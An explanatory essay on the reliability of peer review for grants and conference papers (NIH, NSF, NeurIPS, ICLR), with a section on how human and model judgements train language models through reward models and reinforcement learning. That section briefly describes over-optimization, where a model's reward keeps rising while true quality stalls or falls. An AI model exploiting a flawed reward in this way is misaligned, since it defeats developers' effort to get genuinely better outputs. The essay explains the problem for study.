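# When evaluators cannot rank the best outputs reliably

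## How reviewers score work, and what reliability and validity mean

Research funders and conferences usually choose among submissions by peer review. Specialists read and score the submissions, and the funder or conference mostly takes those with the highest scores. Companies that train AI language models rely on a similar step, in which people or other models judge which of several outputs is best. In both settings, the judges can usually tell poor work from good but have much more trouble ranking the good work.

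Suppose a 20-member panel can fund 10 of 100 research proposals. On a scale where low scores are better, five proposals score between 12 and 17, well ahead of the rest. The next eight all score 20, 21 or 22, and only five awards remain. If one member votes 4 instead of 2 on a proposal, its average rises by a tenth of a point and its final score goes from 21 to 22, which can decide whether it is funded.

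### From votes to awards

This example uses the scale of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the procedure. At least three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application and give it a preliminary score for overall impact, from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel generally discusses only the better-scoring half, and then every member votes, including those who wrote no critique. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute (NIAID), explains how the votes become a score. Members vote privately in whole numbers, and NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a score of 13.

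Many applications also receive a percentile. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from the neurology institute NINDS, defines it as the application's rank among those the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. Ranking within a panel removes the difference between harsh and generous panels, if the panels receive equally good work.

An institute could then set a funding line, which the NIH calls a payline, at the score or rank where the money ran out. In an older example from NIAID, the payline was the 12th percentile, so the institute automatically funded every application ranked 12 or better, except those with administrative problems. About half of the institutes used paylines until January 2026, when an NIH (2025) policy ended the practice. Institute directors still weigh the scores, along with the critiques, the institute's priorities, the applicant's career stage and the geographic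 spread of grants.

In August 2026 NIH proposed to go further. It called scores "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability" and suggested telling applicants and its own program staff only whether an application fell in the top quarter, the second quarter or the undiscussed half. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected. It accepted that scoring may not separate two closely ranked applications, but said the difference between the top and bottom of a review group may still be consequential. These positions are compatible, because a score can be good at separating the 5th percentile from the 40th and nearly useless at separating the 11th from the 13th.

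Large machine-learning conferences select papers in much the same way. Each paper typically goes to three or more reviewers, who score it on a numerical scale, and the authors reply to the reviews. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends acceptance or rejection, and the program chairs decide the borderline cases. No score guarantees acceptance, but the chairs usually have a rough acceptance rate in mind, which acts as a cutoff, like a funding line.

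### What a score is made of

A simple model of a single score has three parts:

score = true quality + leniency + remainder

True quality is the item's unobserved merit, which reviewers are trying to measure. Leniency is a reviewer's tendency to score everything high or everything low. The remainder is everything else that affected the score a particular reviewer gave a particular item.

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, divide the remainder further, with terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's work on noise in human judgement. Pattern noise belongs to the pairing of reviewer and proposal: one reviewer is consistently harsher than colleagues on quantitative proposals, another on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is the variation that the same person would show on the same application on a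 different day. (Their name for leniency is level noise.)

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Occasion noise is random error, and averaging reduces it. Leniency does little harm when everyone scores every proposal, since a reviewer who gives each one an extra point shifts them all equally. It does real harm when different proposals go to different reviewers, as happens with preliminary NIH scores and with conference papers. Pattern noise is harder to classify because some of it comes from real differences in standards. For example, two competent reviewers may weigh novelty and rigour differently. Averaging their scores produces a compromise between their standards, and the funder has to decide whether it wants that compromise, since statistics can't settle the question.

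Separating pattern noise from occasion noise requires the same reviewer to score the same proposal twice. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* calls the consistency between those two scores test-retest reliability, and notes that most research on grant review has looked instead at agreement between reviewers.

The average also does not show how much reviewers disagreed. At a webinar, NIH (2026) described one application that receives 3, 3 and 3 from its assigned reviewers and another that receives 1, 3 and 6. Both can end with a final score of 30 after discussion.

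### Inter-rater reliability

Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items and not from differences between reviewers. A value of 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. For one reviewer:

R₁ = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of error)

Error here includes both leniency and the remainder. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) use this simple version in *When zero may not be zero* and acknowledge that it does not treat individual reviewers' harshness or leniency as a separate source of variation. Under the model, R₁ is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposals.

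Funders rarely rely on one reviewer. When n reviewers score each proposal and their errors are independent, the error variance of the mean is only one nth as large, while the variance of true quality stays where it was. Putting that into the ratio gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

Rₙ = n × R₁ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × R₁)

Erosheva and colleagues estimated R₁ at 0.34 from the preliminary scores of 2,076 NIH applications. For three reviewers, the formula gives 3 × 0.34 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61.

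A reliability of 0.61 is good by the rule of thumb that Erosheva and colleagues adopt, which counts anything from 0.60 to 0.74 as good, but it falls below the 0.75 threshold that Hesselberg and colleagues use. They calculate from published single-reviewer figures that reaching 0.75 would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per application. At the NIH's single-reviewer reliability of 0.34, it would take six. Each added reviewer also helps less, since going from one reviewer to three adds 0.27 to the reliability and going from three to six adds only about 0.15.

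The formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent. Panel discussion makes their votes dependent, so 20 votes taken afterwards provide much less information than 20 separate readings. The 0.34 is for the full range of submissions. True quality varies less among the best proposals, which lowers the ratio even if reviewers are just as careful (range restriction).

If three-reviewer averages have a reliability of 0.61, and true quality and errors follow normal distributions, the better of two proposals one standard deviation apart in true quality gets the better average about 81% of the time. If the proposals are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, the figure is about 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

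Bartoš and Martinková (2022) apply the same model to award decisions in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*. With the NIH's reliability, an average of 2.79 reviewers and 18% of applications funded, they estimate that about 40% of the applications selected by score would not belong to the true top 18%. By the same calculation, if 100 proposals competed for 10 awards with three reviewers each, four or five of the awards would go to proposals outside the true top ten. Most such errors happen near the cutoff, where the proposal that wins and the one it displaces are of similar merit, so they are less serious than they sound. But the estimate assumes that reviewers are measuring the right thing, and the true error rate is higher if they are not.

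### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later outcome, such as citations or patents. It is usually measured as a correlation, which is only as meaningful as the outcome chosen. As Erosheva and colleagues note, grant review has no accepted gold standard, and critics argue that citation counts fail to track novelty and rigour. A weak correlation may therefore reflect poor reviewing, a poor measure of success, or both.

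Reliability limits validity. Under the model above, a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That maximum is 0.58 for one NIH reviewer and 0.78 for the mean of three. The limit matters when testing AI reviewers against human ones. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement among the humans limits how closely any other system can be expected to match them. An AI system's score can therefore differ from a single reviewer's without being wrong.

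High reliability, however, does not guarantee validity. Three reviewers who all distrust untested methods might give every proposal with a familiar method a 2 and every proposal with a new one a 5. Their scores would match perfectly, so reliability would be 1. If the new methods then produced the most important results, the panel would have ranked the proposals in the wrong order, and the scores would not reveal the error. At the same NIH webinar, Nora Volkow, who directs the National Institute on Drug Abuse, recalled hearing a similar concern from the field, that review panels were very conservative about risky, innovative ideas.

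The score model attributes a shared preference of this kind to the proposal rather than to any one reviewer, so the reliability formula counts it as true quality. This is systematic error, and adding reviewers with the same preference only measures that preference more precisely.

### How judgements train a language model

A language model can produce many answers to the same prompt, and developers use judgements of those answers to make better ones more likely. Most commonly, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. This is easier than assigning a number, and it removes the effect of leniency, because a generous judge still has to prefer one of the two.

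People cannot judge the millions of answers that training requires, so developers fit a reward model: a second model that scores outputs and stands in for human judgement. A standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

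A gap of 1 means judges should prefer A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0.1 means about 52%, so a single human choice between closely matched answers is very weak evidence of which is better.

Developers also use a language model as the judge. They give it the prompt, the answers and some instructions, and it returns a preference or a score. This costs little, so they can repeat it many times. But repeated verdicts from one model are like repeated readings by one reviewer. Averaging them reduces occasion noise but does not change the judge's fixed preferences, so it would be wrong to count ten such verdicts as ten reviewers in the Spearman-Brown formula.

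The next step is reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so that training maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the starting model's. To compute it, one takes outputs from the trained model, divides each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. If the distribution hasn't changed, the result is 0. An output that has become twice as probable has a log ratio of ln 2, about 0.69. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model. The penalty is needed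 because the reward model learned from answers similar to the starting model's, and its scores become less trustworthy on unfamiliar ones. Without some restraint, the reward can keep rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimization.

Best-of-n is simpler and does not change the model. The developer draws n answers to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest score. This also shifts the distribution of what users see, by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. With n = 16, the developer faces the same problem as a grant panel that can fund only one of 16 proposals.

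A reward model typically gives scores to several decimal places, so exact ties are rare and one answer nominally wins even when the leading answers differ by less than the model's own error. The grant panel has the same difficulty with its scores of 20, 21 and 22. Its position is not unusual. Funders typically draw the line somewhere between the top 10% and the top 20%, where scores do little to predict later results, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025). When the items still in contention are closer together than the scores can resolve, funders, conferences and AI developers could choose among them by chance, give them all the same score, or pay for better measurement. Which of these makes sense depends on how much of the disagreement is random error, how much is systematic error, and how much is a real difference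 over what counts as good work.

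## Agreement between reviewers on the best proposals and papers

Giving the same work to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their choices is the most direct way to find out how much a decision depends on who the reviewers are. Funders and conferences seldom do this because it doubles the reviewing. In the few existing experiments, two groups judging work of mixed quality agree well above chance but far from perfectly. The evidence on the best work alone is more limited, but it shows much less agreement.

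### Grant proposals

Research of this kind began with Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, who published "Chance and Consensus in Peer Review" in *Science* in 1981. They used 150 proposals on which the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government funder of basic research, had recently decided, with 25 funded and 25 declined in each of three fields (chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics). A second set of reviewers, recruited through the National Academy of Sciences, rated the same proposals under NSF's procedure for reviews by mail. About four reviewers rated each proposal each time. Cole and colleagues then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by each set of average ratings, and counted a "reversal" whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. A quarter of the proposals were reversed, whereas random ratings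 would have reversed half. From this they concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on which reviewers happened to be chosen.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected to most of the steps that led to this conclusion. In 1975 NSF had funded between 36% and 41% of new proposals in these fields, so a sample split evenly between funded and declined proposals did not resemble what its program directors faced. The directors also read the reviewers' comments, which the rankings ignored, so a change in rank was not the same as a reversed decision. And the count of reversals added nothing to the correlation between the two sets of average ratings, which was 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. Harnad is right on that point, because if the ratings follow a normal distribution, correlations of this size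 put between 27% and 30% of proposals on opposite sides of the midpoint, slightly more than Cole and colleagues counted. Harnad also thought it a mistake to equate disagreement with randomness, since some disagreement is informed and useful to science. The study could not test this because it recorded only how far the averages differed, not why.

Because each average combines four reviewers' scores, a correlation of 0.62 implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29. Hesselberg and colleagues found similar values, between 0.18 and 0.29, in more recent data from four Norwegian funders, covering 2013 to 2024.

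These samples mixed strong proposals with weak ones, but Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) studied only strong ones in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. Following NIH's procedure, 43 reviewers scored and critiqued 25 oncology applications, all of which NIH had eventually funded. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. Even at the top of that interval, the average of three reviewers' scores would have a reliability of only 0.33, about half the 0.61 for three reviewers across the full range of NIH applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee reply in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity* that estimates of zero are quite likely in a sample of top proposals, even when reviewers agree across the full range.

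Pier and colleagues also compared the critiques with the scores. Reviewers did not agree on an application's strengths and weaknesses, and they had no shared rule for turning the number of weaknesses into a score. One reviewer might list three weaknesses and give a 2, while another might list three and give a 5. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that each reviewer was internally consistent, but the inconsistency between reviewers in turning weaknesses into scores surprised the researchers.

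Correcting for harsh and generous scorers is unlikely to remove much of the disagreement between reviewers. When Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled every reviewer's scores in the Norwegian data to take out leniency, the average disagreement fell by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. A reviewer who follows a steady private rule can still cause this kind of disagreement, called pattern noise, by penalizing some kinds of flaw more than others.

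Expertise doesn't seem to improve agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that reviewers chosen for specialist knowledge would agree more, but found about 15% more disagreement among them. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers who never conferred. They called an application fundable if its average score was better than 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, which about 15% achieved. Both reviewers scored these applications as fundable only 33% to 35% of the time, and both scored the rest as unfundable 81% to 82% of the time. The more expert pairs agreed no more often than the less expert ones.

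Much of this contrast is arithmetic rather than evidence that reviewers recognize bad work but not good work. The figures imply that a pair of reviewers agreed about roughly 74% of all applications, and that a single reviewer rated about 18% of them fundable. Two people who each picked 18% at random would agree 71% of the time, mostly because both had said no. When a label is rare, reviewers agree much less on which applications deserve it than on which do not, almost regardless of how they judge, so any test of agreement on the best applications needs a comparison with chance. Two reviewers' scores were in fact closer for the top applications (about 0.6 points apart) than for the others (about 1.0).

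### Conference papers with two committees

The best data of this kind come from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), a leading machine learning conference whose program chairs have twice sent a tenth of all submissions to two committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisit the first experiment, which they ran as chairs in 2014. Of the 166 papers that completed it, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44. They had 22 acceptances in common, compared with about 11 expected by chance, so each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. Cortes and Lawrence point out that a share based on some 40 papers has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so "half" is a rough estimate.

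Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance of reviewers' scores into the parts introduced earlier. Leniency accounted for 0.24, the view of a paper that its reviewers shared for 1.28, and each reviewer's particular view of a paper for 1.27. They therefore call about half of a typical score subjective once leniency is removed, and regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But the model implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers, and each committee had at least three reviewers per paper. Averages of three independent reviewers should correlate at about 0.75, which is about three standard errors above the observed figure.

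A likely reason is that reviewers of the same copy read each other's reviews and discussed the paper, so their scores moved together. A model fitted to only one committee's scores will include that shared movement in its estimate of the paper's quality. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) similarly found that discussion raised agreement within grant panels from 0.08 to 0.67 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but left agreement between panels at −0.05. Discussion among reviewers would also explain why Cortes and Lawrence's simulation, which assumed three independent reviewers, predicted that the committees would share about 63% of their accepted papers, but they shared half. A correlation of 0.55 between committees of three implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.29, the same as for the NSF proposals of the 1970s.

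By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. The chairs that year repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They gave each selected paper twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, then split them at random between two copies of the paper (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Different senior area chairs, who oversee the area chairs, handled the two copies, and none of the reviewers or area chairs knew that a second copy existed. Authors knew about both copies and had instructions to answer each set of reviews separately.

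The analysis covers 882 papers. One committee accepted 206, the other accepted 195, and both accepted 99. They reached different decisions on 203 papers, or 23.0%. If each had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have differed on 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The analysis found no sign that growth had made the process less consistent since 2014.

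Authors withdrew 118 of the papers after seeing the reviews, and the analysis counts each as an agreement. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, and their improvement over chance falls from 35% to about 31%. Some authors also put more effort into the copy with better scores. For 50 papers, they answered only that copy's reviews. This could make the two committees more likely to disagree, although only two of the 50 papers were accepted.

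### What the committees disagreed about

Two committees can disagree about a paper because it is borderline, because they value different things, or because one of them missed an error. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. They received answers on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right.

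In their earlier recommendations, area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a level. If a marked decision counts as consistent with the neighbouring one, the rate of disagreement drops from 23.0% to 16.0%. Randomness near the cutoff therefore accounts for a good part of the disagreement, but not most of it. In 24 cases, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions. Some disagreements were over how much a contribution was worth. In others, one committee had found closely related earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The chairs eventually rejected four papers for a fatal flaw after one committee had accepted them, including one that the committee had picked for special attention.

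More careful reading would help reviewers catch errors they now miss, but it would not resolve their disagreements about value. In a parallel survey, the same chairs asked co-authors to rank the papers they had written together. The co-authors disagreed about the papers' relative merits about a third of the time, although they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer.

Cortes and Lawrence argue against pursuing consistency above all else, because when a committee makes mistakes, variation between reviewers at least keeps it from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. They also report that accepted papers' scores did not correlate with later citations, so a committee using perfectly repeatable scores might still have missed the most influential work.

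### An estimate from public scores

Duplicating hundreds of reviews takes a lot of work. In October 2026, an independent researcher tried to get the same information from the public scores of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) covers 134,912 reviews of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025.

The method first uses an ordered-probit model, which treats each score as reflecting a continuous impression equal to the paper's quality plus the reviewer's noise. The cutpoints that convert impressions into scores are estimated separately for each year to allow for ICLR's changes of scale. Next, a logistic regression estimates how a paper's chance of acceptance depends on the average and spread of its scores. Finally, a simulation draws two committees for each paper, each with as many reviewers as the conference typically used that year, and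 counts how often their decisions differ.

The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year. Paper quality accounted for 38% to 58% of the variance in the underlying impressions. With four reviewers, the second committee rejected 23% to 40% of the papers that the first had accepted. This rate is lower than at NeurIPS, but ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers it decides on, about 40% in recent years.

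Huang checked the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per committee, which was probably the usual number, the simulation gave 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% for the real committees. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008). With three reviewers it gave 24.0%, within the margin of error. So the method probably makes reviewing look more consistent than it is. As with the 2014 data, Huang suggests this is because ICLR publishes only the scores reviewers settle on after discussion. Another possible cause is that the simulated area chairs always follow the scores. When Huang made their decisions partly random, disagreement with four reviewers rose to 25.7%.

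The check can rule out very consistent reviewers but not very noisy ones. The simulation still matched the experiment when Huang forced the quality share down to 20%, but clearly failed to match it at 70%. The data do not identify reviewers, so the model cannot separate harsh reviewers from erratic ones. Huang also registered the analysis plan after starting to fit the models, and chose four reviewers as the main comparison even later. The range of 20% to 25% is best read as a low estimate. Huang found no robust trend over nine years in which submissions grew about 24-fold. Disagreement rose when the number of reviewers was held fixed, but about two-thirds of that rise came from authors withdrawing more of the weak papers, on which committees would have agreed.

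### The top of the 2021 conference

So far the comparison has been between accepted and rejected papers, with the cutoff near the top quarter. The 2021 experiment also gives some evidence about choices much nearer the top. NeurIPS presents most accepted papers as posters, highlights some as spotlights, and gives a few a full talk, called an oral. That year the whole conference had 2,019 posters, 260 spotlights and 55 orals.

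Among the 882 duplicated papers, one committee chose 29 as orals or spotlights and the other chose 25, with three in common. If each had picked at random, they would have shared about 0.8 papers (29 × 25 ÷ 882). The actual overlap was between three and four times that, yet Beygelzimer and colleagues put the committees' choices only 8% above chance. Both figures are correct, because the committees differed on 48 papers, about 8% fewer than the 52 expected from random choice. When so few papers are chosen, chance produces almost no overlap, so a few shared papers can be several times the expected number and still reduce disagreement only slightly.

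Three shared papers are also very few to draw conclusions from. Random choice would produce three or more about 5% of the time, and a process that yielded almost nine on average could produce as few as three. The data are consistent with committees that can barely identify the best papers and with committees that are moderately good at it, but they rule out anything close to full agreement.

The two committees together recommended six papers as orals, and in each case the other committee accepted the paper as a poster. The other committee rejected 26 of the 48 papers recommended as spotlights (54%) and 177 of the 347 recommended as posters (51%). It was therefore not detectably more likely to accept a paper recommended as a spotlight than one recommended as a poster.

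If orals were rejected by the other committee as often as accepted papers in general, both committees would accept all six less than 2% of the time. This suggests there may be a small group of papers that nearly any committee would accept. But the pattern was noticed only after the results were tabulated, and with none of six rejected, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 46%. The committees also didn't agree that these six were the best, since neither gave any of the other's orals an oral or even a spotlight. The spotlight figure is more precise, but with 48 recommendations the true rate could still be anywhere from about 40% to 67%.

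Beygelzimer and colleagues also examined how consistent the conference's decisions would have been with a different cutoff. They used the area chairs' marks to simulate a somewhat stricter or more lenient conference, and the choice of orals and spotlights to simulate an extremely strict one. The table gives the share of each committee's accepted papers that the other would have rejected. The last column gives the calculated share if acceptance depended only on average scores, these scores followed a normal distribution, and the two committees' averages had the correlation that Beygelzimer and colleagues observed, 0.586.

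| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejected by the other committee | If chosen at random | Expected from the score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% | 74% |
| All but the posters marked as possible rejections | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% | 55% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% | 49% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections marked as possible acceptances | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% | 40% |

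The last column rises with selectivity even though the calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate about every paper. When a conference accepts the top third, many of the accepted papers are far enough above the cutoff that they would get in even with an unlucky set of reviewers. When it accepts only the top 3%, few papers are far above the cutoff and many more are just below it. Some of the papers just below get in because their reviewers happened to score them generously, and a second committee would make different errors and accept different ones.

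At the actual cutoff, the calculation comes within two percentage points of the real result. For orals and spotlights, it predicts about seven shared papers, but there were three. Luck could explain that gap, and so could the way the conference chooses these papers. Area chairs and program chairs also consider how interesting a paper will be to a broad audience, and people may differ on that more than on whether a paper is sound. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise future chairs that a much more selective conference may also be more arbitrary. At an acceptance rate of 34.4%, the committees would still have been only 35% better than chance, the same as with the actual decisions, so accepting more papers would bring little benefit by that measure.

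## Why agreement falls when only the best work is compared

Reviewers could agree less about the best work for three reasons. The best proposals may be closer together in true quality. Reviewers make random errors, which matter more when the differences in quality are small. Reviewers may also hold different standards, so two of them can rank the same proposals differently without either making a mistake.

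### Range restriction

The reliability formula shows how a narrow range lowers agreement. A reliability of 0.34, the NIH figure for one reviewer, corresponds to a true-quality variance of 0.34 and an error variance of 0.66, in units that make the total 1. Suppose a funder discards the weaker proposals, and the variance of true quality among the rest is a quarter of what it was, or 0.085. Reviewers are as careful as before, so the error variance stays at 0.66:

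R₁ = 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.66) ≈ 0.11

Averaging three reviewers cuts the error variance to 0.22. Reliability is then 0.61 across the full range of proposals, but 0.28 among the best ones if the variance in true quality falls to a quarter. This drop is realistic because, if true quality follows a normal distribution, the top fifth of proposals have about 22% of the variance of the full set.

Two Norwegian funders in the study by Hesselberg and colleagues illustrate the effect. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed from an application's mean score by 0.54 points on average, the smallest disagreement at any of the four funders. At the Kavli Trust, the average difference was 1.00. Yet single-reviewer reliability was 0.18 at Dam, the lowest of the four, and 0.26 at Kavli. Dam's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.84, compared with 1.64 at Kavli.

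These figures imply that the variance between applications was more than five times as large at Kavli as at Dam. If Dam's applications had varied as much as Kavli's, its reviewers would have had a reliability of about 0.55, even with errors of the same size. That is an upper estimate, because Kavli's 12 reviewers may have used more of the scale.

### How the estimates reach zero

Erosheva and colleagues measured how quickly reliability falls as the range narrows. They used the preliminary scores of the 2,076 NIH applications and scores from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which organized the reviews of 72 applications to a biomedical program. Both sets included the weak applications. Three reviewers scored each AIBS application from 1 (best) to 5 in steps of 0.1, and no panel met.

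Across all applications, single-reviewer reliability was 0.37 at AIBS (95% interval 0.22 to 0.52), close to the NIH's 0.34. The reliability of the average of three AIBS reviewers was 0.64. Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the applications by average score and re-estimated reliability for only the top part of the ranking. When they kept less than 74% of the applications, the estimate was exactly zero for AIBS and almost zero for the NIH. Below 69%, it was zero for both. When they started from the lowest-ranked applications instead, the estimate began to rise once they included more than 40% of the AIBS applications or 45% of the NIH ones.

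Removing the weakest third eliminated measured agreement, a much larger drop than range restriction alone would cause. If a funder could keep the top 70% by true quality, the formula would still give a single-reviewer reliability of 0.20.

Part of the explanation is the way likelihood methods estimate variance. They compare two quantities. The within-application mean square (MSW) is the average variance among scores for the same application. The between-application mean square (MSB) is the variance of the applications' average scores, multiplied by the number of reviewers, n. If all applications were equally good, their averages would still differ by chance, and the two quantities would be about equal. Only the excess counts as evidence of real differences:

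estimated variance of true quality = (MSB − MSW) ÷ n

When MSB is smaller than MSW, the variance estimate would be negative. A variance cannot be negative, so the method sets the estimate to zero, which makes the reliability zero too.

With two or three reviewers per application, the estimated variance in true quality can easily be zero. Erosheva and colleagues give an example based on the top 55 AIBS applications, with a true-quality variance of 0.015 and an error variance of 0.386. The mean square between applications (MSB) should then average 0.386 + 3 × 0.015, or 0.431. If it falls one standard deviation below that, to about 0.35, the estimate is zero even though the applications differ in quality. Under these assumptions, an estimate of zero would occur about a third of the time. With 25 applications and 83 scores, as in the study by Pier and colleagues, a true reliability of 0.10 would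 produce an estimate of zero about one time in five. Bayesian methods average over all plausible values of the variance instead of picking the most likely one. The Bayesian estimates for the top NIH applications were close to zero but never exactly zero.

The more important cause of the NIH result is the design of the test. Erosheva and colleagues ranked the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured. An application ranks high partly because it is good and partly because its reviewers happened to be generous. Keeping only the top of the ranking therefore removes both real and chance variation between the average scores, which shrinks MSB, but leaves the disagreement among each application's reviewers, measured by MSW, as large as before. The estimate can then reach zero even though the applications still differ in quality. Bad luck cannot explain the result, because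 the top 69% still contains more than 1,400 applications, and with so many, even a reliability of 0.05 would almost never produce a zero by chance.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if quality and errors follow normal distributions. The table gives the reliability after three kinds of selection, starting from a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34.

| Applications kept | Selected by true quality | Selected by three reviewers' average, then scored by new reviewers | Selected by three reviewers' average, estimated from the same scores |
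|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Top 70% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Top 50% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Top 20% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0 |

For the top fifth of applications, a test that reuses the scores would give a reliability estimate of zero, although the average of three new reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.45. In this model, the estimate reaches zero when either the best or the worst 55% or so of applications are kept. In the real data, it reached zero at about the top 70% and the bottom 45%. A long tail of poor scores would produce that asymmetry, because cutting off the tail removes much of the variance.

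A better test would have one group of reviewers do the ranking and would measure agreement within another group. The small studies that come closest to this still found less agreement than the table suggests. The upper limit in the Pier study was 0.14, compared with 0.21 in the table for the top fifth. That gap would disappear if the NIH had picked out the best applications much more accurately than three reviewers can. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees agreed on three orals and spotlights, although the correlation between their scores predicted about seven. Neither result is strong evidence alone, but together they suggest that range restriction is not the whole explanation.

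### What a reliability of zero means for funding

Erosheva and colleagues argue that the Pier result does not prove peer review is arbitrary throughout, as some readers have concluded (they cite an example from 2020). NIH reviewers score each application against every application they might conceivably receive, so their reliability should be measured across all submissions, and by that measure they do well. Busy reviewers may also concentrate on separating the weakest applications from the rest, and might draw finer distinctions among the best if asked to do only that.

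But funders make their decisions within the restricted range. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, accept that telling the best proposals apart matters when funders support fewer than 10% of applications. They argue that existing scores cannot show whether reviewers can do this, because the reviewers were rating the full range. The NIH's second stage, in which a panel discusses only the better applications, in principle gives reviewers the narrower task. According to research they cite, though, assigned reviewers mostly keep their first scores and the other panel members follow those scores closely.

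Hesselberg and colleagues are stricter. They consider the process unreliable if a plausible change of reviewers would reverse a funding decision, whether the cause is a narrow range, legitimate diversity or noise. This is clearly right for an applicant near the funding line. But that doesn't mean the funder should discard its scores, which may still have worked well for removing the weak applications.

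A reliability coefficient is a poor tool for studying the top of the range, because it depends on the mix of applications as well as on the reviewers. As alternatives, Erosheva and colleagues mention reporting the reviewers' error in points on the rating scale, and estimating how often an application of a given true quality would fall on the wrong side of the funding line.

In the AIBS example, an error variance of 0.386 means that a single reviewer's score is typically off by about 0.62 points on the five-point scale, and the average of three by about 0.36. With three reviewers, an application whose true quality is 0.2 points above the funding line would miss out on funding about 29% of the time. Unlike reliability, that percentage does not depend on which other applications are in the sample.

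### Disagreement as information

The calculations so far have treated all differences between reviewers as error. The philosopher Carole Lee, a co-author of the Erosheva study, had questioned that assumption some years earlier in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012). She notes that reliability research borrows its standards from psychological testing. Single-rater reliability is above 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test, and grant reviewers score close to the Rorschach figure. This comparison reflects badly on reviewers only if every submission has one overall quality, on a single scale, that they are all trying to judge.

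Lee describes two reasons why reviewers' scores can differ. An editor may ask one reviewer to check the statistics and another to judge the theory. If the statistics are good and the theory is weak, their scores should differ, but the reviewers don't disagree, because they have judged different things. Reviewers may also accept the same criteria and apply them differently. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, observed that two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they have different views of which phenomena matter most. Two reviewers who both value novelty can likewise disagree about whether a project is novel.

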